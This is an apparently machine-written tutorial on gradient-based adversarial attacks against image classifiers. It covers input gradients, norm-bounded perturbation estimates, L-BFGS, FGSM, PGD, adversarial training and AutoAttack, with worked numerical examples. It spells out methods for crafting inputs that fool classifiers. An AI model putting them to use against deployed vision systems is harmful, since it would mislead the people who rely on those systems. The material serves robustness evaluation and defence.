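# Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples: How Loss Gradients Find Input Perturbations and Set Their Size

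## Input gradients and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model changes its answer. In the standard illustration, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig, but labels it "airliner" after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) use this example in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, and credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the effect in deep neural networks.

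Most methods for finding such patterns use the input gradient, which is the list of rates at which a number inside the network changes as each pixel changes. Anyone with full access to the network can compute it, because a neural network is a differentiable function of its input (nearly everywhere). The gradient's direction shows which way to change the input, and its length gives an estimate of how far. The distance estimate is less reliable than the direction because it extrapolates from the slope at a single point.

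### Scores, loss and margin

Take a classifier with $C$ classes. Its input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers; for an image these are the pixel values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each class $k$ the model computes a score $z_k(x)$, known as a logit, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

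Training minimizes a loss, a number that is small when the model does well. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$ for input $x$. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and $\log 2$ (about 0.693 in natural logarithms) when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

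The margin is simpler. It is the score of the current class minus the score of its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

For an input that the model classifies correctly, the current class and the correct class are the same, so $y$ can stand for both. The prediction changes when the margin reaches zero, but with more than two classes, this doesn't happen at a fixed value of the loss. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.45, which is a loss of 0.80. The prediction is wrong if another class has a probability above 0.45, and right if the remaining 0.55 is spread evenly over the other nine classes. Depending on how the remaining probability is distributed, the loss at which the prediction changes ranges from $\log 2$ to $\log 10$, about 2.30.

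Current attacks optimize one or the other of these numbers. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared more than a hundred implementations of gradient-based attacks and report that most attacks now use the cross-entropy, the difference of logits (which is the margin) or a rescaled version of that difference.

### Derivatives with respect to the input

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data. An attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, usually to raise the loss. Both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back towards the input. Training uses only the derivatives with respect to the weights, but continuing the same pass to the input layer also gives $\partial L/\partial x_i$ for every input coordinate $i$.

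A network with one hidden layer shows what comes out. Let hidden unit $j$ compute $h_j = \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, which is the common ReLU nonlinearity, and let each score be a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j v_{kj} h_j$. Then

$$\nabla_x z_k = \sum_{j\,:\,h_j > 0} v_{kj}\, w_j$$

The input gradient of a score is a weighted sum of the first-layer weight vectors of the hidden units that are active on that input. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, which is why Mądry and colleagues describe ReLU networks as piecewise linear functions of their input.

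Backpropagation computes all $d$ derivatives with one forward pass and one backward pass. Without it, finding the gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would require changing each of its 150,528 values slightly in turn and rerunning the model each time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) relied on this efficiency for their attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

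The loss and the margin each have an input gradient, and it pays to keep the loss gradient and the margin gradient apart. With two classes the chain rule links them exactly:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x m$$

The loss gradient points in the opposite direction to the margin gradient, and its length is the margin gradient's length multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. A model that is confident in the correct class therefore has a small loss gradient, whether or not a small perturbation could remove its margin.

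All of this requires access to the model's architecture and weights, a setting usually called "white-box". *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) defines it as the attacker knowing everything about the model, including its weights and gradients. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses a narrower definition in its taxonomy of attacks, where a white-box attacker also has the training data and an attacker with the model and its parameters but not the data is "gray-box". The distinction hardly matters for input gradients, since the backward pass doesn't use the training set. A black-box attacker can typically only send inputs and read the outputs. NIST acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong, but says their purpose is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. It also notes that images suit gradient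 methods because their values form a continuous domain.

### Norms and the two attack problems

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that the attacker adds to $x$. To call it small is to choose a norm. Three are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

A limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") caps the change to each pixel separately and allows every pixel to change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and a limit on it favours sparse perturbations, which alter a few coordinates a lot. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, names $\ell_\infty$ as the most common choice in attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues justified using it by noting that many digital images store 8 bits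 per pixel and discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier ought not to change its output when every pixel moves by less than that.

With a norm in hand, there are two different problems an attacker may want to solve. A fixed-budget attack takes a largest allowed size $\varepsilon$ and does as much damage as it can within it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

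A minimum-norm attack takes the damage as given and makes the perturbation as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \le 0$$

In both, every coordinate of $x+\delta$ must stay between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid input. A typical budget is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, the example Cinà and colleagues give.

The minimum-norm problem is more informative than the fixed-budget problem. Some perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$ flips the prediction exactly when the minimal perturbation is no larger than $\varepsilon$. An evaluator who knows the minimal size for each image in a test set can therefore compute the model's robust accuracy (the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack) for any budget chosen afterwards, whereas a fixed-budget run gives it for only one. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive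 Norm Constraints* (2021) describes this as the main advantage of the minimum-norm approach.

Finding the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction is also the harder problem. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that it has no closed-form solution, so in practice solvers use gradients to refine a perturbation iteratively. The perturbation a solver returns does flip the prediction, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum, but the solver's output doesn't show how far above the minimum it is. A first-order estimate needs only one gradient and no search, but it can be too high or too low.

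### Two first-order rules

Let $q(x)$ be any number that the model computes from its input, and let $g$ be the input gradient of $q$ at $x$. For a small perturbation,

$$q(x+\delta) \approx q(x) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The remaining step is to maximize $g \cdot \delta$ over perturbations $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The solution depends on the norm used to measure that size.

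- Under $\ell_\infty$ each coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. Coordinate $i$ contributes most when it moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, and then it contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The total is $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. (The fast gradient sign method is this step, applied to the loss.)
- Under $\ell_2$ the dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when $\delta$ lies along $g$, and the total is $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$.
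- Under $\ell_1$ the coordinates share one total of $\varepsilon$. A unit of movement in coordinate $i$ changes $q$ by $|g_i|$, so the attacker does best to put everything on the coordinate where $|g_i|$ is largest. The total is $\varepsilon \|g\|_\infty$.

In each case the gain is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's size in the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ of size at most 1. By Hölder's inequality, the dual of an $\ell_p$ norm with $p \geq 1$ is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. So $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are each other's duals, and $\ell_2$ is its own. Some attacks instead measure a perturbation by the number of coordinates it changes, which is called $\ell_0$. This is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the count, and the argument here does not cover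 it.

Two rules follow. To first order, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes $q$ by at most

$$|\Delta q| \le \varepsilon \, \|g\|_*$$

and the best direction attains the limit. Read the other way round, a change of $c$ in $q$ needs a perturbation of size about

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{c}{\|g\|_*}$$

The first of these formulas matches the fixed-budget problem, and the quotient is the first-order estimate for the minimum-norm problem.

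Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the fixed-budget rule with $q$ as the loss: an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the loss gradient, to first order. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, solve the same expansion for the distance. They write $\ell_0$ for the smallest loss at which the model misclassifies the image (no relation to the coordinate count above), and estimate the minimal perturbation as

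$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x)}{\|\nabla_x L\|_*}$$

For the cross-entropy, they can only bound $\ell_0$ above by the logarithm of the number of labels. With ten classes, this bound leaves the numerator uncertain, for the reason given earlier, so it is safer to divide a margin instead.

The derivation does not require $q$ to be a loss. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, apply it to the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Their formulas look different because their $\varepsilon$ multiplies the raw gradient and so is not the size of the perturbation. A step of $-\varepsilon g$ has length $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ and lowers the output by $\varepsilon \|g\|_2^2$, so the change per unit of length is again $\|g\|_2$.

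The same reasoning applies to the margin, where the required change equals the margin itself. However, the strongest rival class can change as the perturbation grows, because a class that starts further behind may overtake first if its score rises faster.

$q$ can also be an internal coefficient, a number inside the model that measures how strongly a hidden unit or feature direction is active on the input. The backward pass then starts from that number instead of from the output. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.1, an attacker wants to raise it to 0.7, and its input gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of 3. The estimated $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. A coefficient has no natural threshold like a margin of zero, so the attacker must choose how much to change it.

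### A four-coordinate example

The rules are easiest to check on a model small enough for pencil and paper. Consider a linear classifier with two classes and four input coordinates, whose margin is

$$m(x) = 0.5\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4 + b$$

and suppose that at the input in question the margin is 0.2. The margin gradient is $(0.5, -0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, here and everywhere else. Its $\ell_1$ norm is 1.0, its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ and its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.5. To flip the prediction, the margin has to fall by 0.2. Dividing by the dual norms gives minimal perturbations of size 0.2 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.333 in $\ell_2$ and 0.4 in $\ell_1$.

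*Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) gives the closed-form solution for the $\ell_\infty$ case, which subtracts $\left(m/\|g\|_1\right)\mathrm{sign}(g)$ from the input. The $\ell_2$ solution subtracts $\left(m/\|g\|_2^2\right) g$, and the $\ell_1$ solution changes only the first coordinate. The table lists the three vectors and the size of each in all three norms.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Size in $\ell_\infty$ | Size in $\ell_2$ | Size in $\ell_1$ |
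|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $\ell_2$ | (−0.278, 0.167, −0.056, −0.056) | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| $\ell_1$ | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three vectors bring the margin to zero. For the $\ell_\infty$ vector, the four contributions are −0.1, −0.06, −0.02 and −0.02. The weak third and fourth coordinates move as far as the first under $\ell_\infty$, a fifth as far under $\ell_2$, and not at all under $\ell_1$. Each vector is the smallest only in its own norm's column, so a size such as "0.2" means little unless the norm is given.

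Random noise of the same size is much less effective. If each coordinate moves by plus or minus 0.2, with the sign decided by a coin toss, there are sixteen possible patterns. Seven lower the margin, seven raise it and two leave it unchanged. Only one brings it to zero. The average change is zero, and the typical change (the root mean square) is 0.12, against 0.2 for the pattern that follows the gradient. In $\ell_2$ terms, a random direction of length 0.333 typically moves the margin by 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues make the general point that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the hallmark of adversarial noise is that the contributions of its coordinates add up, whereas those of random noise cancel.

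The contrast grows with the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates of equal gradient size instead of four, the aligned perturbation moves the margin 100 times as far as coin-toss noise typically does. This fits the empirical results that Mądry and colleagues review, in which random noise rarely fooled networks but steps along a computed attack direction readily did.

The example and the two rules ignore the requirement that inputs lie between 0 and 1, so they can underestimate the perturbation needed. Suppose the first coordinate is 0.1. The $\ell_1$ solution lowers it by 0.4, which would take it below zero. The attacker can lower it by at most 0.1, which removes 0.05 from the margin. The remaining 0.15 has to come from the second coordinate, the next best, at a rate of 0.3 per unit. If that coordinate has room to rise by 0.5, the smallest allowed perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.5, 0, 0)$.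 Its $\ell_1$ size is 0.6, which is 50% larger than the estimate of 0.4.

### The same example through the loss

If the margin is linear in the input, dividing it by the norm of its gradient gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction, ignoring the box constraint. The estimate is slightly off when it is computed from a loss applied to the same model. With two classes, the cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The loss is 0.598 at a margin of 0.2 and $\log 2 = 0.693$ at a margin of zero, where the prediction flips, so it has to rise by 0.095.

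The loss gradient is the margin gradient times $-(1-p_y)$, and here $1 - p_y = 0.450$. That makes it $(-0.225, 0.135, -0.045, -0.045)$, with an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.450. The first-order estimate of the minimal $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is

$$\frac{0.693 - 0.598}{0.450} = 0.211$$

and the exact value is 0.2. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ estimates are too large by the same 5.5 per cent. The direction is still perfect: the loss gradient is a multiple of the margin gradient, so both lead to the same perturbation vector apart from its length. Goodfellow and colleagues make this observation about logistic regression, where a sign step on the loss is the most damaging perturbation in the box and not an approximation to it.

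The error arises because the loss is curved. Its slope with respect to the margin is 0.450 (in absolute value) at the starting point and 0.5 at the boundary, so the loss rises faster than the tangent line predicts and reaches the threshold sooner. With a linear margin, this always makes the estimate too large. The size of the error depends on the scale of the scores, which has no bearing on robustness. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no predictions or minimal perturbations. The margin is now 2 and the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient is 10, so their quotient is still 0.2. But the loss now starts at 0.127 and its gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.19, so the loss-based estimate is 0.475, more than twice the true value. At still larger scales, the loss gradient nearly vanishes and the estimate becomes meaningless. Either gradient norm therefore has to be compared with the change that the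 attacker needs, because it doesn't measure robustness by itself.

The first-order estimate is generally exact only for linear functions. For other functions, it omits a remainder that grows with the square of the perturbation's size, at least where the function is smooth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the omitted terms could outweigh the linear one for perturbations of finite size, but the linear term dominated in their experiments.

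If the margin curves as the perturbation grows, the linear estimate of the size needed to change the prediction can be too high or too low. With the same starting margin of 0.2 and initial slope of −1 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ size, but with an added curvature $\kappa$, the margin at size $t$ along the sign direction is $0.2 - t + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2$. The estimate is 0.2 for any $\kappa$, because it depends only on the value and slope at $t = 0$. The margin reaches zero at 0.183 when $\kappa = -1$ and at 0.225 when $\kappa = 1$. If $\kappa$ exceeds 2.5, the margin starts rising before it reaches zero, so no perturbation along that line changes the prediction, though one in another direction might.

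## Raising the loss within a fixed budget: the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

An attacker with a fixed budget can take one large step using the gradient at the original input, or several shorter steps, recomputing the gradient after each. Both methods are simpler than a related older attack, which was slower and tried to solve the minimum-norm problem.

### The L-BFGS attack

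Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a wrong label $l$ for each image and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifier output it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label. It jumps from one value to another and is constant in between, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty that a gradient method can work on:

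$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

This is the loss for the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards $l$. They minimized the sum with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within set limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. An outer search adjusts $c$. A large $c$ favours small perturbations but may leave the label unchanged, so the best result comes from the largest $c$ that still produces $l$. The paper gives this as the minimum $c$, which would be right if $c$ multiplied the loss instead. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

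They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2 / d}$, which is the $\ell_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$. On MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier trained with very strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Multiplying by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ gives $\ell_2$ norms of about 1.6 and 3.9. For AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

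Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either of the two MNIST networks with hidden layers and a sigmoid nonlinearity. Adversarial distortions of only 0.058 and 0.065 made the same networks misclassify every image.

In the three linear classifiers, the distortion rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14 as weight decay increased. Smaller weights alone can't explain this, because rescaling all the scores leaves the minimal perturbation unchanged. The decay presumably changed the direction of the weights as well as their size. Stronger decay also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

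### One signed step

L-BFGS needs many gradients per image. Goodfellow and colleagues cut this to one. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the best first-order step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

To steer the model towards a chosen wrong label, the attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of that label's loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this targeted form and note that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

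The method came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist at all. Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity in deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough, provided the input has many dimensions. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs, and let $m$ be the average absolute value of a weight. A signed step changes the score by

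$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with $n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the score moves by 3.9. With 150,528 inputs and the same average weight it moves by 753. (That comparison is too generous, because weights are usually smaller in models with more inputs, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues put the growth nearer to $\sqrt{n}$.)

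Designers choose components such as ReLU units because near-linear behaviour makes a network easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suspected that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for a step computed from a linear approximation to fool them. Such steps did fool the models they tested, which included maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The test data included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

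| Model and data | $\varepsilon$ | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The value of 0.25 is about eight times today's usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Their own CIFAR-10 budget applies to pixels preprocessed to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not on a scale of 0 to 1.

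In the best-known example, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a signed step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it labels the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, measured after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to real numbers.

These results are better evidence for the direction of the gradient than for the first-order estimate of distance. A successful attack at 0.25 shows that the loss there is high enough to change the prediction, but not that it rose by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, as the linear approximation predicts. Some evidence suggests that the loss soon departs from this approximation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites a finding by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues that FGSM produces an error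 rate of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for every $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 32 (out of 255). If the approximation held, the loss would rise sixteen times as much at $\varepsilon = 32$ as at $\varepsilon = 2$, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate that barely changes.

### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues got better results by splitting the single step into several smaller ones and clipping the total to the same budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for optimizing a function inside a limited region, and started it from random points. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself rises.) Each iteration computes

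$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the whole attack runs as follows.

1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each coordinate of $x$, and start from there.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point, with the weights fixed.
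3. Move every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a coordinate is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it to the nearest value within $\varepsilon$. Clip it to the range from 0 to 1 as well.
5. Go back to line 2, for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows. The attack succeeds if any run changes the prediction.

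For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they trained against 7 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a run can reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it.

The $\ell_2$ version replaces the sign of the gradient with $g/\|g\|_2$, the gradient divided by its length. The projection scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$ and leaves others unchanged.

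### Two steps where one overshoots

A function of two coordinates is enough to show what the extra steps are for. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to two pixels, and let the attacker maximize

$$f(u,v) = -0.3 + 2u - 8u^2 + v$$

We can treat $f$ as the negative of the margin, so that the prediction changes when $f$ rises above zero. The budget is 0.4 in $\ell_\infty$. The gradient is $(2 - 16u,\; 1)$, which equals $(2, 1)$ at the original input, so both components are positive there. To keep the arithmetic simple, both attacks start at the original input instead of at a random point.

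| Position | $(u, v)$ | Gradient there | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | −0.30 |
| After one step of 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | (−4.4, 1) | −0.38 |
| After a first step of 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | (−1.2, 1) | −0.02 |
| After a second step of 0.2 | (0, 0.4) | (2, 1) | 0.10 |

The linear approximation predicts that the single large step will bring $f$ to $-0.3 + 0.4 \times 3 = 0.9$. In fact $f$ falls to −0.38, further from changing the model's prediction than before the attack, because the slope in $u$ changes sign at $u = 0.125$ and the step goes well past that point. The two-step attack also overshoots at first, but when it recomputes the gradient, the slope in $u$ is negative, so the second step moves $u$ back while still raising $v$, which changes the model's prediction.

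A third step of 0.2 would take the attack to $(0.2, 0.6)$. The second coordinate is over budget, so the projection returns the attack to $(0.2, 0.4)$, where $f$ is 0.18. The fourth step leads back to $(0, 0.4)$, and from then on $f$ alternates between 0.10 and 0.18. The attack never reaches the true maximum of 0.225, at $(0.125, 0.4)$, because each fixed step of 0.2 jumps over it.

### The gradient's magnitude does not set the step length

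Multiplying $f$ by 1,000 changes only the scale of the last two columns in the table. The gradient at the start becomes $(2000, 1000)$, but its signs are the same, so the attack visits the same points. Dividing $f$ by 1,000 also leaves the path unchanged.

So the gradient's magnitude doesn't affect the length of a signed step. It does affect how much a step of size $\alpha$ raises the loss, which to first order is $\alpha \|g\|_1$. On a model with a small gradient, PGD's steps are as long as usual, but each raises the loss less. The same is true of steps that divide the gradient by a norm, such as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" and "Fast Gradient $L_\infty$" methods in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The practical reason Mądry and colleagues give for using the sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose.

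The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a "fast gradient value" method that adds the raw gradient, including its magnitude, to the image. The step size therefore depends on the scale of the loss, and the input to a very confident model, whose loss gradient is small, would hardly change. The method also doesn't limit how much a single pixel can change.

The scale of the gradient doesn't affect a signed step unless an entry is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of that entry is then also zero, so the step doesn't change the corresponding pixel.

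### What the restarts find

PGD follows the local slope, so each run can end at a local maximum of the loss when there is a higher one elsewhere in the box. Mądry and colleagues found this to be less of a problem than they expected for a function as complicated as a network's loss. They plotted 20 runs from random starts for individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and in each case the loss rose quickly, levelled off and ended at similar values. For five images they repeated the experiment with 100,000 random starts each. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attacks.

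The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in directions almost at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dips in the middle but stays well above its value at a random point. There are evidently many separate ways to raise the loss by about the same amount.

From this they conjectured that no attack using only loss gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They admit that isolated higher maxima could exist, and five images are a small sample. Restarts can also help even when they reach similar losses. On their robust MNIST network, 100 steps of PGD left an accuracy of 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with twenty. The extra starts caused errors on another 2.5% of the images, which presumably lay close to the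 point where the prediction changes.

Some of the perturbations they found had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they pointed in directions where the loss initially decreases. The overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. Even the direction of the initial gradient is therefore only a rough guide over the whole budget, which is why the attack recomputes the gradient.

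### Adversarial training

If an attack is fast enough, developers can run it during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, but L-BFGS was too slow for anything larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM instead, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM versions of the same images, which they recomputed at every update using the current weights. For a maxout network on MNIST, this training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

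To check whether training on any altered images would have the same effect, they also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% with $\pm\varepsilon$ noise on every pixel and 90.4% with uniform noise, so the noise hardly helped.

Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a single optimization problem with an attack inside it:

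$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization over $\delta$ is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimization over the weights $\theta$ is training. One signed step solves the inner problem exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, but PGD only approximates the solution for a network. Training runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using only the perturbed images.

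Each weight update changes which perturbation is worst, so this procedure may not lower the outer objective. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst perturbation, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU units aren't continuously differentiable and PGD doesn't find the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

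The choice of attack in the inner problem affects how robust the trained network is. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ had no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, though the same networks learned the task when trained on clean images.

Their 2017 scores were the best at the time. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, their network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. A normally trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single FGSM step. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, their network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with normal training, so their method reduced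 accuracy on clean images.

Robust accuracy is measured with particular attacks, and a better attack can only lower it. The drop from 56.1% to 45.8% on one unchanged network is an example.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, many published defences had proved much weaker than claimed, often because their developers had tested them with a badly tuned PGD. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. They also noted that with a fixed step the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running an attack for 1,000 iterations is little evidence of its strength.

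Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed box, and halves it when progress stalls. It takes stock at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early search is long and the later adjustments come more often. At each checkpoint the algorithm halves the step in either of two cases:

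- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value has not improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also includes some of the previous movement, a technique called momentum.

The two-pixel example shows why this helps. With the fixed step of 0.2, $f$ kept alternating between 0.18 and 0.10. Restarting from the better point, $(0.2, 0.4)$, with a step of 0.1 leads to $(0.1, 0.4)$, where $f$ is 0.22, almost the maximum of 0.225.

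On real models, the gain from the adaptive step alone is modest. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, the most successful fixed-step version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD lowered this to 54.00%. Replacing the cross-entropy with a rescaled difference of logits lowered it further to 48.53%, so the choice of objective had a larger effect than the adaptive step.

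AutoAttack combines APGD with other methods and has no settings for the user to tune. It runs four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD on the rescaled difference of logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same number of classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the attacks helps catch adversarial examples that any one of them would miss. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%.
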